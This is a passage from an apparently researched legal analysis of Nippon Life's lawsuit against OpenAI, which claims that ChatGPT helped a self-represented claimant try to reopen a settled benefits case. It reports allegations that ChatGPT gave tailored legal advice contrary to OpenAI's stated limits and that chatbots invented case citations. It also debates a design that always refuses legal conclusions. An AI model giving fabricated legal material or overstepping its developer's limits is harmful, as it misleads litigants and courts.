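Nippon Life quoted the filing in its March 2026 complaint, so Dela Torre must have written it in September 2025, almost six months before the OpenAI lawsuit began. If Bayles describes the filing correctly, the insurer had already raised a claim against OpenAI by then, in some form that she had seen. This makes it more likely that Nippon Life did more than draft the counterclaim it seems to have prepared for the second lawsuit.

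It is unclear whether Nippon Life ever obtained her chats. Bayles describes three decisions in which courts disagreed about whether an opponent may see such material. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that legal privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's queries to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The defendant had a lawyer, who did not know about the queries. Magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado ruled for plaintiffs without lawyers, treating their chatbot material as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot demand. The Michigan judge reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons", which is close to what Dela Torre had written.

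Once Dela Torre was representing herself, her position resembled that of the Michigan and Colorado plaintiffs. The resemblance is less clear for the exchange about Probst's letter, because Nippon Life says she fired her lawyer only afterwards.

According to entry 177, Dela Torre used ChatGPT because she had no lawyer and thought it could help. This ordinary explanation partly counters the insurer's portrayal of her as a woman using a machine for revenge, but it does not show that the settlement was defective.

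Her description of ChatGPT also helps Nippon Life, perhaps more than she realised. The insurer alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed the chatbot to give legal help, and she says much the same, although ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that OpenAI did not build specifically for people in court. The passage helps OpenAI somewhat too, because in it she defends ChatGPT and does not complain that it misled her.

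### "Final and enforceable"

Dela Torre made a much more damaging statement in entry 121 of the second lawsuit, where, according to Nippon Life, she conceded that the settlement was "final and enforceable". The entry must date from between 15 July 2025, when she filed entry 112, and 26 July, when she filed entry 134.

Nippon Life quotes only those three words. They may come from her effort at the time to stop the arbitration. If the settlement had ended the dispute for good, she could argue that the insurer had nothing left to arbitrate. The words would then be an argument against Nippon Life, not an admission that she had been wrong to challenge the agreement. The timing fits this explanation, but confirming it would require the rest of the entry.

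Whatever her purpose, the concession is hard to reconcile with her motion to reopen. She had grounds to argue that the settlement should not bind her if she never agreed to its terms. But if it was final and enforceable, so was her promise to give up claims over the policy, which left her little basis for suing Nippon Life again. She could accept the settlement and still pursue her claims against Davies and Allsup, because they did not depend on undoing it.

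People without lawyers often argue whatever seems useful at the time, without noticing how it affects their other arguments. Lawyers also argue in the alternative ("there was no contract, and if there was, you broke it"), but they label the alternatives so that the court does not take one as a concession. Dela Torre may have meant to do something similar and failed to say so, or she may have changed her mind.

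### Her words through her opponent

Dela Torre appears to have made no public statement outside court, and she did not respond to Bayles's request for comment. Probst and Edward Dabdoub, the other lawyer who represented her, also seem to have said nothing publicly about the blank signature page. Their silence proves little, because lawyers owe former clients confidentiality and are limited in what they can say to the press to defend themselves.

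Most readers therefore know her words through Nippon Life, the company she was suing. It quotes her in fragments, usually to show that she was angry or wrong. It reproduces three of her requests for judicial notice at length, but to show that they look like ChatGPT's work. It does not reproduce her motion to reopen, which is the best starting point for her full account.

Even the motion may not be in Dela Torre's own words, because Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted it. If words such as "coercive" appear in it, they could be hers or the chatbot's. Either she gave ChatGPT the basic story, including the signature page, or ChatGPT made it up.

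### The case for using a chatbot in court

Americans have long had the right to represent themselves in federal court, but licensing laws bar unlicensed people from doing legal work for others, even for someone who cannot afford a lawyer. Kalish explains that these laws exempt only people who act for themselves, so an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help as ChatGPT would have broken the law.

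She also has no right to a free lawyer. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Gideon v. Wainwright* guarantees a lawyer to people accused of serious crimes who cannot afford one, but there is no equivalent right in civil cases such as insurance disputes. According to Bayles, the Legal Services Corporation, a non-profit that offers civil legal aid to people on low incomes, reported in 2022 that it received 1.9 million requests for help a year and turned down half of them for lack of resources.

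Bayles cites more recent figures on people who go to court without lawyers. They filed half of new federal appeals in 2025, and an analysis of federal courts and some states by the law firm Fisher Phillips found that employment cases brought without a lawyer rose 49% between 2024 and 2025. These figures don't explain why people go to court alone. Some of the increase in employment cases may reflect chatbots making it easier to sue, rather than lawyers becoming harder to get.

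David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, notes that people without lawyers often face banks, corporate landlords or the government. He argues that if the alternative is no help, policymakers should give weight to an imperfect tool that lets someone get through a case. He adds that licensing protects the public from bad legal services but can also protect lawyers' earnings. *All rise! ChatGPT stands accused of practicing law without a license*, a Miami Herald editorial from June 2026, asks why lawyers should be able to use AI when ordinary people in court cannot.

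Much of what people without lawyers lack is knowledge of legal form and procedure. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor interviewed by Pierga, saw as a judge's clerk that they could not put their arguments in the way the court required and did not understand the rules of evidence or when briefs were due. They have long relied on books of standard forms. A chatbot can also fit the form to the person's own facts and explain what each part is for.

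Nippon Life argues that the trouble with Dela Torre's hands would have kept her from filing so much alone. If so, she had another reason to want such help, since the chatbot also served as her typist, and few people would object to that.

Some courts now offer chatbots. According to Pierga, the federal court for the Northern District of New York has a "virtual assistant" that answers questions and guides people through procedure, and Alaska's courts worked with the company LawDroid on an AI assistant for people without lawyers. These tools are narrower than ChatGPT, but they make it difficult to argue that a layperson should never ask a chatbot a legal question.

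Pierga and Bayles argue mostly from need and give few examples of people who did well. The closest in Pierga's article is a January 2026 decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The judges suspected that a man without a lawyer had cited cases invented by AI. They declined to punish him and sent his case back to the lower court to continue, but reminded people in his position that "accuracy and honesty matter". His case survived, but there is little reason to credit the chatbot, since its suspected contribution was the citations that put him at risk of punishment. The Michigan and Colorado plaintiffs won protection for their chatbot material, but those rulings do not show that a chatbot helped them win a case.

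The clearest practical success Bayles describes involved lawyers. At a Tennessee clinic that helps people clear their criminal records, volunteer lawyers used AI to finish in minutes paperwork that had taken an hour, and spent the time saved talking to their clients. This is good evidence that AI can help scarce lawyers do more, but weaker evidence for using AI without a lawyer.

### She had a lawyer

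The obvious objection is that Dela Torre had lawyers, unlike the people whom legal aid turns away. At least two represented her in the benefits lawsuit, and they got her a settlement. When she asked Probst about reopening it, he answered within four days. The Miami Herald editorial concedes that its writers do not know the details of her relationship with her lawyers, but calls it sensible to advise a client to forget about reopening a properly closed case "unless something drastic has changed".

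Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people they can't do what they want. Such answers, including Probst's letter, are a large part of what a client gets from a lawyer, though they rarely feel like help. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts told Bayles that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice", and this applies even more to someone who already had good help. Bad filings can also lead to fines. Pierga mentions fines of $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan for people without lawyers whose court papers contained material invented by AI.

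Dela Torre had good reason to want a second opinion. She was asking Probst whether the settlement he had helped negotiate was flawed, and he had an obvious interest in saying no. If he had also pressed her to sign, he was the wrong person to judge it, even if he read the release correctly. But she needed that second opinion from another lawyer with no stake in the answer, and an hour of that lawyer's time would have cost far less than a lawsuit. It is not known whether she looked for one.

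The access argument fits her later position better. By the summer of 2025 she was facing an insurer with its own lawyers, in a federal lawsuit and in an arbitration that the insurer had started. Few lawyers would have taken over the case at that stage for a client with little money, and she had deadlines to meet whether or not she had been wise to begin. A chatbot that explained the insurer's motions and helped her answer them would have given the kind of help its defenders have in mind. The January 2025 motion to reopen is much harder to defend this way, because her lawyer had just told her that she could not reopen the case.

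## OpenAI's account: the choices were the user's

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing mainly that the insurer had sued the wrong party. It told the court, in a passage RTÉ quotes, that Dela Torre "was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool" for representing herself. OpenAI argued that whether her arguments were appropriate was a question about her own actions, for the judge in her cases to decide.

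OpenAI's account fits how the papers reached the court. Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT filed anything. Dela Torre filed each paper as her own, and under Rule 11 a person without a lawyer is responsible for what she signs, just as a lawyer is. If her papers were abusive, the court could fine her or restrict her filings.

Dela Torre herself objected to the idea that someone else was responsible for her conduct. On 8 July 2026 she filed a notice in the OpenAI lawsuit, although she is not a party to it. *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers, describes how she used the notice to accuse Nippon Life of portraying her as a vengeful, calculating litigant in one courtroom and as a helpless "induced victim" in another. The firm mocks the notice for its chatbot-like prose and a wrong date, but her complaint is fair.

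But OpenAI needs to show more than that Dela Torre made her own decisions, because interference with a contract always involves someone else's choice. If a manufacturer persuades a supplier to break its contract with a rival, the manufacturer may be liable even though the supplier chose to break it.

OpenAI also says users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. That would be a good defense if Dela Torre sued OpenAI over bad advice. Nippon Life never accepted those terms, so they cannot bind it. They are still some evidence of OpenAI's intent, because it is harder to accuse a company of wanting people to act on legal advice when it has told them not to.

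### Whether ChatGPT can know about a contract

OpenAI says Nippon Life's interference claim lacks two required elements, knowledge of the settlement and an intention to have it broken.

OpenAI bases its argument on how ChatGPT works. The program finds patterns in the user's text and predicts which words should come next. OpenAI quotes a court opinion that called such systems "word guessers" and argues that a word guesser cannot know that a settlement exists or want anyone to break it. The company also argues that ChatGPT cannot encourage conduct, according to a summary of the motion in Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026). It concludes that the claim that ChatGPT "knowingly" induced a breach is wrong as a matter of law, whatever the conversations contained.

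The description of ChatGPT that Kalish quotes from OpenAI's motion repeats, almost word for word, a paragraph of Nippon Life's complaint. This was shrewd of OpenAI, because the insurer can hardly dispute its own account of the technology.

But how ChatGPT works does not settle what OpenAI knew, a point central to Nippon Life's response on 3 July. Nippon Life has sued the company, not the program, and it cites OpenAI's monitoring of conversations as evidence of knowledge and its training of the model as evidence of intent.

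The monitoring argument is weak so far. The automated systems described in Nippon Life's complaint look for harmful or forbidden content, and would not necessarily have flagged Dela Torre's chats. The insurer's claim that OpenAI had no rule against legal advice until late October 2025 also weakens the argument. If there was no such rule, it is unclear why a system that looked for violations would have flagged her requests for help with a court motion.

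The intent argument has a similar problem. Even if OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, as Nippon Life alleges, that does not show that it wanted a particular settlement broken. American tort law sometimes treats a result as intended if the defendant was substantially certain that it would follow. Nippon Life could say that OpenAI must have known ChatGPT would help some users break some contracts, but OpenAI could have known that without knowing about this one.

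Nippon Life also cites legal scholars at Stanford who found that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persisting, adapting and strategising without human correction. OpenAI replies that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. Dela Torre's case looks like a poor example even on the scholars' test, because the persistence seems to have been mostly hers. Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT did more than respond to her.

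The insurer's precedents offer its case some support, but they are not close matches. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, and *Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants. Both support the idea that a company can be responsible for what its software does, but neither required the plaintiff to prove that the company knew about a particular contract.

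As a fallback, Nippon Life argues that intent is a question of fact, which a judge should not decide before the parties exchange evidence. That is usually right, but a plaintiff must first allege facts that make the intent plausible. Based on public information, intent is the weakest part of Nippon Life's case.

### Defences that would also protect a human helper

Several of OpenAI's other arguments do not depend on artificial intelligence and would apply in much the same way if a neighbour had written Dela Torre's papers.

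OpenAI says Illinois does not allow interference claims based on conduct in an earlier lawsuit. It also relies on the litigation privilege, which protects people from being sued over what they say or file in court. The privilege exists because people might otherwise be afraid to bring or defend a case, and because judges can punish abuse themselves. OpenAI was still making both arguments in July, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026). The privilege applies less obviously to a company whose software drafted the papers than to Dela Torre.

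OpenAI also argues that challenging a release does not breach it. A release normally gives the other side a defence. If Dela Torre sues over the policy, Nippon Life can use the release to have the claim dismissed. A promise never to sue is a separate term, though many settlements contain both. In its complaint, Nippon Life describes a release and Dela Torre's promise to dismiss the benefits lawsuit, which she did, but does not mention a promise not to sue. Without one, Nippon Life may have trouble showing that even her decision to add it to the second lawsuit was a breach.

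OpenAI says that abuse of process requires misuse of a court's power over a person or property, such as an arrest or a seizure, and that filing too many motions is not enough. This standard would rule out most of the 87 papers Nippon Life objects to. The February 2025 subpoena comes closest to meeting it, because it purported to command the insurer to hand over documents.

These arguments get less attention than the one about word guessers, but they may be more likely to end the case because a judge could accept them without deciding what ChatGPT is.

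### The usage policy of 29 October 2025

OpenAI restricted tailored legal advice before 29 October 2025, although Nippon Life's charge of complicity rests on the assumption that it had no rule against such advice until then. From January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies barred developers building products on its models from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the developer disclosed the use of AI. The October 2025 version replaced separate sets of rules with a single list for all products. It forbade tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

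After online posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer discuss legal or medical questions, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied it. He wrote that this was not a new change to the terms and that the model behaved as it had before.

Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI had long disapproved of unsupervised legal advice, but the earlier rule was for developers, and it is doubtful that it covered a woman asking ChatGPT questions at home. The insurer has a weaker case when it says that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave, also had no such limit until October 2025. Under the first version, published in May 2024, the models were already supposed to give information on legal topics without giving regulated advice. That corrects the complaint but doesn't help OpenAI much, because it means that the company had set this limit before Dela Torre asked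 for her motion, and that ChatGPT, if the allegations are true, violated it.

Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter and filed the motion to reopen nine months before the change, and most of the listed papers in the second lawsuit also predate it. So OpenAI cannot use the new wording to show that she broke the rules with those papers. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Bayles that the provision will probably protect the company against claims involving future litigants.

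Nippon Life may also have trouble using the policy change. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot prove fault by pointing to a precaution the defendant took after the harm. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to fix things. Nippon Life would have to offer the new policy for another purpose, such as showing that a restriction was feasible if OpenAI denied it.

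A rule for users also does not stop the software from answering. Nippon Life says ChatGPT helped with every paper on its lists, up to eight of which may date from after the terms changed. McCreary asks whether, if a court found the new terms inadequate, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have to reprogram their chatbots to refuse legal questions, and then questions about flying a plane.

### A useful legal tool without legal knowledge

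OpenAI tells the court that ChatGPT is "a helpful tool and research aid" that improves access to justice, but also that it "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". Kalish objects that the company wants the benefit of two incompatible claims. Houston Harbaugh reads the motion as a request to forget OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as clever. *OpenAI Cracks Murky AI Mystery* (Evans, 2026) mocks it by asking which law school ChatGPT attended.

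The best answer to the apparent contradiction is that OpenAI's praise is about what people can do with ChatGPT, and its denial is about what ChatGPT knows or wants. A book of court forms helps people write motions, but nobody thinks the book knows the law or their contracts. This answer works reasonably well against the claims for interference and for aiding an abuse of process, because both depend on a state of mind.

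This argument works less well against the claim for unlicensed practice of law. OpenAI's phrase "any degree of legal knowledge or skill" echoes a definition that Illinois courts have used for decades, under which a service counts as legal practice if it requires such knowledge or skill, even if the provider has none. An unlicensed man who drafts motions for his neighbours still breaks the law if he is ignorant of it, and the law exists in large part because of such ignorance.

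ChatGPT also differs from a book because it allegedly fitted its arguments to Dela Torre's own story. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a Missouri federal court let customers pursue a claim that the document-preparation company had practised law without a licence. The judge wrote that using a computer program instead of pen and paper did not change "the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom's employees also reviewed the documents, and Nippon Life does not allege that anyone at OpenAI reviewed Dela Torre's.

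### The Illinois licensing statutes

Nippon Life pleaded the Attorney Act, a statute from the mid-1800s that applies to a "person". It left out the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which dates from 1917.

OpenAI is right that ChatGPT is not a person, but that may not matter much, because OpenAI is a corporation and Illinois's general rules for reading its statutes allow "person" to include one. The 1933 decision that the insurer cites for its broad definition of legal practice was against a taxpayers' association, not an individual. The harder question is whether OpenAI provides a legal service when its software answers a question, or only supplies a tool that the user uses to do her own legal work.

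OpenAI also objects that only licensed lawyers can sue over unlicensed practice, and Nippon Life is an insurance company. The insurer cites *Richard F. Mallen & Associates v. Myinjuryclaim.com*, an Illinois case about a website that generated personalised demand letters to insurers. The case helps Nippon Life argue that a website can practise law, but the plaintiff was a law firm.

The purpose of the Attorney Act is also awkward for Nippon Life. Kalish describes *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court saw the licensing requirement as protecting the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Here, that litigant would be Dela Torre, who has defended ChatGPT, rather than her opponent, Nippon Life.

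### Defective design as an alternative claim

In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argued for a different lawsuit, in which the court would consider whether OpenAI released a badly designed product instead of whether ChatGPT practised law.

A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. The risk here is that someone in a legal dispute gets a confident conclusion about her own case and acts on it. The proposed alternative is a system that always refuses to give tailored legal conclusions, and users could not persuade it to do otherwise. It would also tell the user what information it lacks about the court and the case, and outside experts would vet it before release. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, because a manufacturer cannot disclaim responsibility for an unreasonably dangerous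 design.

This fits the facts better than interference with a contract. Nippon Life would have to prove only that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of harm and could have prevented it, not that OpenAI knew about the settlement or wanted it broken.

Some of the essay's supporting details are unreliable. According to the essay, Nippon Life blames OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT's bar exam results for Dela Torre's belief that it could act as her lawyer. In its complaint, the insurer mentions a score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination but does not connect it to marketing or to anything she believed. The essay also dates the policy change to October 2024, a year too early.

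The kind of harm is a larger obstacle. Since *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), Illinois has generally not allowed product liability claims for purely financial losses, and Nippon Life's loss consists mainly of legal bills. The plaintiff in *Garcia* did not face this difficulty because her son had died. Nippon Life also has not pleaded a product liability claim. It uses product liability to argue that OpenAI should answer for ChatGPT, but its three claims are still the ones it filed in March.

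Fixed refusals would stop bad motions, but they would also turn away people who have a good case and no lawyer. McCreary expects such restrictions to anger many users. A narrower design might have been enough for Dela Torre. ChatGPT could have told her plainly that a signed release and a dismissal with prejudice made success very unlikely, and suggested that she ask another lawyer before filing. Nippon Life does not say whether ChatGPT gave her such a warning.

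### Where the lawsuit stands

Judge John Kness, who is hearing the case, refused to let two non-lawyers who are not parties to it file briefs. OpenAI's last brief on its motion was due on 17 July 2026. The court then put the motion on hold while it considered whether to reassign the lawsuit as related to Dela Torre's own cases. Reassignment could put the lawsuit before a judge who already knows her filings.

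The judge had not ruled on the motion by 9 October 2026. If OpenAI wins, the judge may let Nippon Life amend its complaint, and the insurer could then add a claim under the 1917 statute or one for defective design. If OpenAI loses, Nippon Life can demand the company's records of Dela Torre's account, which should show what she asked, what ChatGPT answered and whether anyone at OpenAI read the conversations.

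## Whether the settlement could be undone, and what the courts decided

Kevin Probst told Dela Torre in January 2025 that she could not reopen her case. His prediction proved right, but his answer, at least as Nippon Life summarises it, slightly overstated the law, because federal judges can and occasionally do reopen cases that ended with prejudice.

She needed to undo both the dismissal and the release. If a judge had set aside only the dismissal, Nippon Life could have raised the release as a defence and probably won on that alone. If a court had cancelled only the release, the dismissal would still have barred her claim for the same benefits.

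### The six grounds of Rule 60(b)

Rule 60(b) covers final judgments, orders and proceedings, including dismissals the parties wanted. On 26 February 2025, in *Waetzig v. Halliburton*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that even a voluntary dismissal without prejudice counts as final, according to Duane Morris' *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That Claims Voluntarily Dismissed Without Prejudice May Be* (2025). The decision came 13 days after Dela Torre lost her motion, but it would not have helped her, because courts already treated a dismissal with prejudice like hers as final. She could already use the rule, but she had difficulty fitting her complaint into one of its six grounds.

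| Ground | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Mistake, inadvertence, surprise or excusable neglect | One year |
| (2) | New evidence that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered in time | One year |
| (3) | Fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by an opposing party | One year |
| (4) | A void judgment | A reasonable time |
| (5) | A judgment already satisfied, based on an overturned judgment, or no longer fair to apply | A reasonable time |
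| (6) | Any other reason that justifies relief | A reasonable time |

Judges cannot extend the one-year limit. A motion on one of the first three grounds must also be filed within a reasonable time, so a judge can reject one filed in the eleventh month if the person had no good reason to wait.

Judges read filings from people without lawyers generously, but this does not lower the standard they must meet. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, for instance, treated one person's loosely framed motion to reopen as a Rule 60(b) motion but found that this did not help him.

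### One or two days to spare

The court dismissed the benefits lawsuit on 24 January 2024, so the one-year deadline for Dela Torre's motion was 24 January 2025. She filed it two days earlier.

She may have had only one day to spare. Under Rule 41, a stipulation signed by everyone in the case ends it without an order from the judge. The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in Illinois, held in *Jenkins v. Village of Maywood* (2007) that a dismissal order entered after such a stipulation has no effect. Her lawyers filed the joint stipulation on 23 January 2024. If everyone in the case signed it, the year ended on 23 January 2025, the day after she filed.

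She filed in time on either count. Probst had written to her on 7 January, when about two weeks remained, and by the deadline she had found the right rule and filed under it. Nippon Life does not say whether ChatGPT warned her about the limit or whether she met it by luck.

The "reasonable time" requirement was more of a problem. She had known since the day she signed whether the signature page was blank and whether her lawyers had pressed her, but she waited more than a year to tell the court.

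### Misconduct by the wrong side

According to Nippon Life, the motion relied on ground (3) for her claim that her former lawyers, Probst and Edward Dabdoub, had coerced her into signing. But ground (3) concerns misconduct by an opposing party, so her claim would not qualify even if it were true.

In *United States v. 7108 West Grand Avenue* (1994), people who had lost their claim to seized property blamed their lawyer's neglect. The Seventh Circuit said that malpractice, even gross malpractice, may be a good reason to recover money from the lawyer but does not justify prolonging the case against the opponent. Because a client chooses her own lawyer, it would be unfair to make the opponent bear the consequences of the lawyer's failings. That decision binds the court where Dela Torre filed.

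Ground (3) required her to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that misconduct by Nippon Life had kept her from presenting her case fairly. It could well have counted as misconduct if, for example, the insurer had withheld a report from its own doctor agreeing that she still met the policy's definition of disability, and she had settled for less because she never saw it. She subpoenaed surveillance records twelve days after the motion, perhaps looking for something like this, but Nippon Life does not describe her as alleging in the motion that it had hidden anything.

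### New evidence that was not new

The motion cited ground (2) for the late delivery of the settlement agreement, which she said contained terms she had not known about. Ground (2) covers evidence that a diligent person could not have found in time to ask for a new trial, which must be done within 28 days after judgment. In her case, the deadline was 21 February 2024.

Her lawyers had the agreement, so she could presumably have gotten it by asking them. If she asked repeatedly and they refused, she would have a much stronger argument that she had been diligent, but nothing in Nippon Life's account suggests that she claimed this.

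Even with better facts about delivery, she would face a second problem. New evidence must be important enough that it would probably have changed the result. The benefits lawsuit was about whether she was still disabled under the policy in November 2021, and the wording of a settlement signed two years later has no bearing on that.

Her other grievance, the missing documents she had mentioned to Probst, was closer to what the rule is for. An overlooked medical report could have changed the outcome of a benefits case. But the argument would still have failed if the report had been in a doctor's files during the lawsuit, because her side could have asked for it. The argument would have been strongest if someone had concealed the report or if nobody could have obtained it at the time.

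### Whether the catch-all could have helped

Courts read ground (6) narrowly, despite its broad wording, "any other reason that justifies relief". In *BLOM Bank v. Honickman*, people suing a bank over Hamas attacks lost their case and their appeal, then asked to reopen the case so that they could file a better complaint. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* recounts that the trial judge refused. The Supreme Court sided with the bank, 9–0, in June 2025. SCOTUSblog's *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* reports the holding that ground (6) requires extraordinary circumstances, even when someone wants to reopen a case only to amend a complaint.

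That decision came four months too late to affect Dela Torre's motion, but the standard was old. In *Ackermann v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court refused to reopen the case of a man who had chosen not to appeal the loss of his citizenship, partly because of the cost, and later regretted it. The Court said the rule does not relieve people of "free, calculated, deliberate choices". A settlement made with a lawyer's advice usually looks like such a choice.

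Blaming the lawyers would not have been enough here either. In *Bakery Machinery v. Traditional Baking* (2009), the Seventh Circuit declined to reopen the judgment even though a company's lawyer had neglected its case and lied to it about what was happening. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient. In *Community Dental Services v. Tani* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, allowed relief under ground (6) because a lawyer had virtually abandoned his client. But Dela Torre's lawyers had obtained a settlement for her, and Probst was still answering her letters a year later.

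Her best argument was probably that she had never agreed to the settlement. In *Brewer v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a lawyer needs the client's express permission to settle a case out of court. If Dela Torre's lawyers had attached her signature to terms she had never approved, they had arguably ended her lawsuit without authority, and a judge might have granted a hearing. She would have needed to file a different motion, about consent, with evidence of what she had seen and when.

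The payment would have been an obstacle even to that motion. A person who learns the terms of an unauthorised deal and keeps the money generally ratifies the deal, which binds her as if she had approved it. Nippon Life paid on 12 January 2024, and there is no sign that the claimant offered to return the money.

Rule 60 has two further routes, neither subject to the one-year limit. One is an independent action, a new lawsuit to set aside an old judgment. The Supreme Court restricted it in *United States v. Beggerly* (1998) to preventing a grave miscarriage of justice. In *Ayres v. MetLife, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), three people without lawyers tried it, along with Rule 60(b), against the result of an insurance case from 1999, and the judge dismissed their complaint. The other route, fraud on the court, is for attacks on the court's own workings,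 such as bribing a judge, so pressure on a client to sign would rarely qualify. Jason Scott invoked fraud on the court without a lawyer in *Scott v. UPS Supply Chain Solutions* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2025), a case begun in 2010.

### The order of 13 February 2025

The court denied Dela Torre's motion 22 days after she filed it. The order is publicly known only through Nippon Life's complaint, which quotes one sentence from it, with cuts. In that sentence, the judge found it apparent that she filed the motion because she had second thoughts about settling, and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon Life adds, in its own words, that the order found the agreement valid and enforceable.

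Nippon Life, Curtis-Ives, Houston Harbaugh and the National Law Review do not name the judge. OpenAI refers to "the district court judge presiding over her cases" in a passage quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The wording suggests, though only weakly, that one judge handled both the benefits lawsuit and the second lawsuit.

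The quoted sentence is about her reasons for filing and doesn't show how the judge dealt with grounds (2) and (3). The judge probably knew she claimed to have settled under duress, since Nippon Life also cites the order for that claim. The full order would show whether the judge briefly rejected both grounds because they fitted her case so badly, or passed over them as regret presented as legal argument.

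Dela Torre had 30 days to appeal, extended by a weekend to Monday 17 March 2025. An appeal was the proper way to challenge the judge's decision, but her chances were poor because the Seventh Circuit gives trial judges wide discretion on these motions. Nippon Life mentions no appeal. On 10 March, a week before the deadline, she added the insurer to the second lawsuit.

This left her in a weaker position than before. The dismissal with prejudice already barred her from suing again for the benefits she had claimed in the first case. Now Nippon Life could also argue that a judge had found the settlement valid and that she could not contest its validity again. OpenAI was not a party to that case, so the finding does not bind OpenAI, which can still argue that the settlement was defective.

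### What a careful adviser might have suggested

According to Nippon Life, Probst's letter told Dela Torre what she could not do. A careful second adviser would probably have agreed with him about the motion, then suggested that she ask her former lawyers for her file, including the emails that would show when they sent her the agreement. That request would have cost little, and all her other options depended on what the file showed.

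If the file supported her, the obvious course was to sue the lawyers for malpractice. Curtis-Ives lists malpractice liability among the ways to hold lawyers to account when their advice causes harm, and the Seventh Circuit had pointed clients towards it in 1994. A malpractice suit would have left the settlement in place and sought the difference from the lawyers.

A malpractice claim in Illinois usually requires an expert witness to show that the lawyer fell below a competent standard. Dela Torre would also have had to prove her loss through a "case within a case", showing that with proper advice she would have got a better settlement or won her benefits at trial. If the insurer was right that she no longer met the policy's definition of disability, her lawyers might owe her nothing even if they had behaved badly.

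She had time to sue her lawyer. Illinois gives a client two years from when she knew, or reasonably should have known, of the injury, but no more than six years after the lawyer's act. Even if the two years began when she signed, she had until January 2026. If they began when she wrote to Probst about her suspicions, they end in early January 2027.

The alternative was to seek to rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and putting both sides back where they were before it. Duress requires a wrongful act or threat that overcomes a person's free will, and money worries alone are not enough. The coercion she described also came from her own lawyers. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, coercion by a third party does not undo a contract if the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the coercion, and gave something of value. Nippon Life had paid money, so this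 rule would probably have protected it unless it knew or had reason to know how her lawyers got her signature.

Fraud would have required a false statement by Nippon Life, or by someone it was responsible for, that she reasonably relied on when she signed the settlement. The insurer's account of her motion describes no such statement.

A third argument, that she had not given up her claim knowingly and voluntarily, fit her story better. She could have made it because the claim arose under ERISA, the federal benefits statute. The Seventh Circuit considers all the circumstances, including whether the person read the release, how long she had to think about it, whether she had a lawyer and what she got in return. If she signed a blank page, the first two factors would favor her, but her lawyers, the payment and a year's delay would count against her.

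Rescinding a settlement normally means returning the money. If Dela Torre was as poor as she told the court, she may have been unable to repay it. Even if she had succeeded, she would only have been back where she was in December 2023, with an untested claim she might lose.

### Whether she broke the agreement

Nippon Life calls the motion to reopen a breach of the settlement, but there is a good case that it was only a failed motion.

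The answer depends largely on whether she gave only a release or also a promise not to sue (a "covenant not to sue"). Suppose a homeowner takes $5,000 from a builder and releases him from any claim over a leaking roof, then sues him about the roof anyway. The builder shows the judge the release and the case ends. He probably cannot sue her for bringing the case, because she never promised not to. If she had promised, he could claim damages for the broken promise.

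Those damages can still be hard to win because they usually consist of the cost of defending the lawsuit, and American courts are reluctant to make one side pay the other's legal fees without a clear agreement. In *Artvale v. Rugby Fabrics* (1966), the federal appeals court in New York said that an ordinary covenant not to sue entitles the winner to fees only when the other side sued in obvious breach or in bad faith. Courts in Illinois need not follow that decision, but it shows why the settlement's wording matters to Nippon Life's claim for $300,000.

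Nippon Life's best reply is that Dela Torre's promise to dismiss the benefits lawsuit with prejudice arguably included a promise to leave it dismissed. Dismissing a case for good would mean little if she could try to revive it a year later. The insurer can also cite the broad release, which by the company's summary freed it from "suits", "proceedings" and even "appeals" over the policy. Some judges might interpret that language as a duty not to sue, while others would say it lists what she gave up and creates no further duty.

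The motion to reopen is a poor test of the theory because the claimant used it to ask whether the settlement bound her. People need a way to ask a court that question, and Rule 60(b) provides one. If the settlement was invalid, there was nothing to breach, and if it was valid, she lost. This defence does not cover the amended complaint of 10 March 2025, because a judge had already ruled on the question.

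An express promise not to sue, or a clause about legal fees, would change this analysis. The agreement is not public, and Nippon Life does not quote either term. If the agreement contains neither, the first claim against OpenAI is weak, because OpenAI cannot have induced a breach if none occurred.

### What became of the second lawsuit

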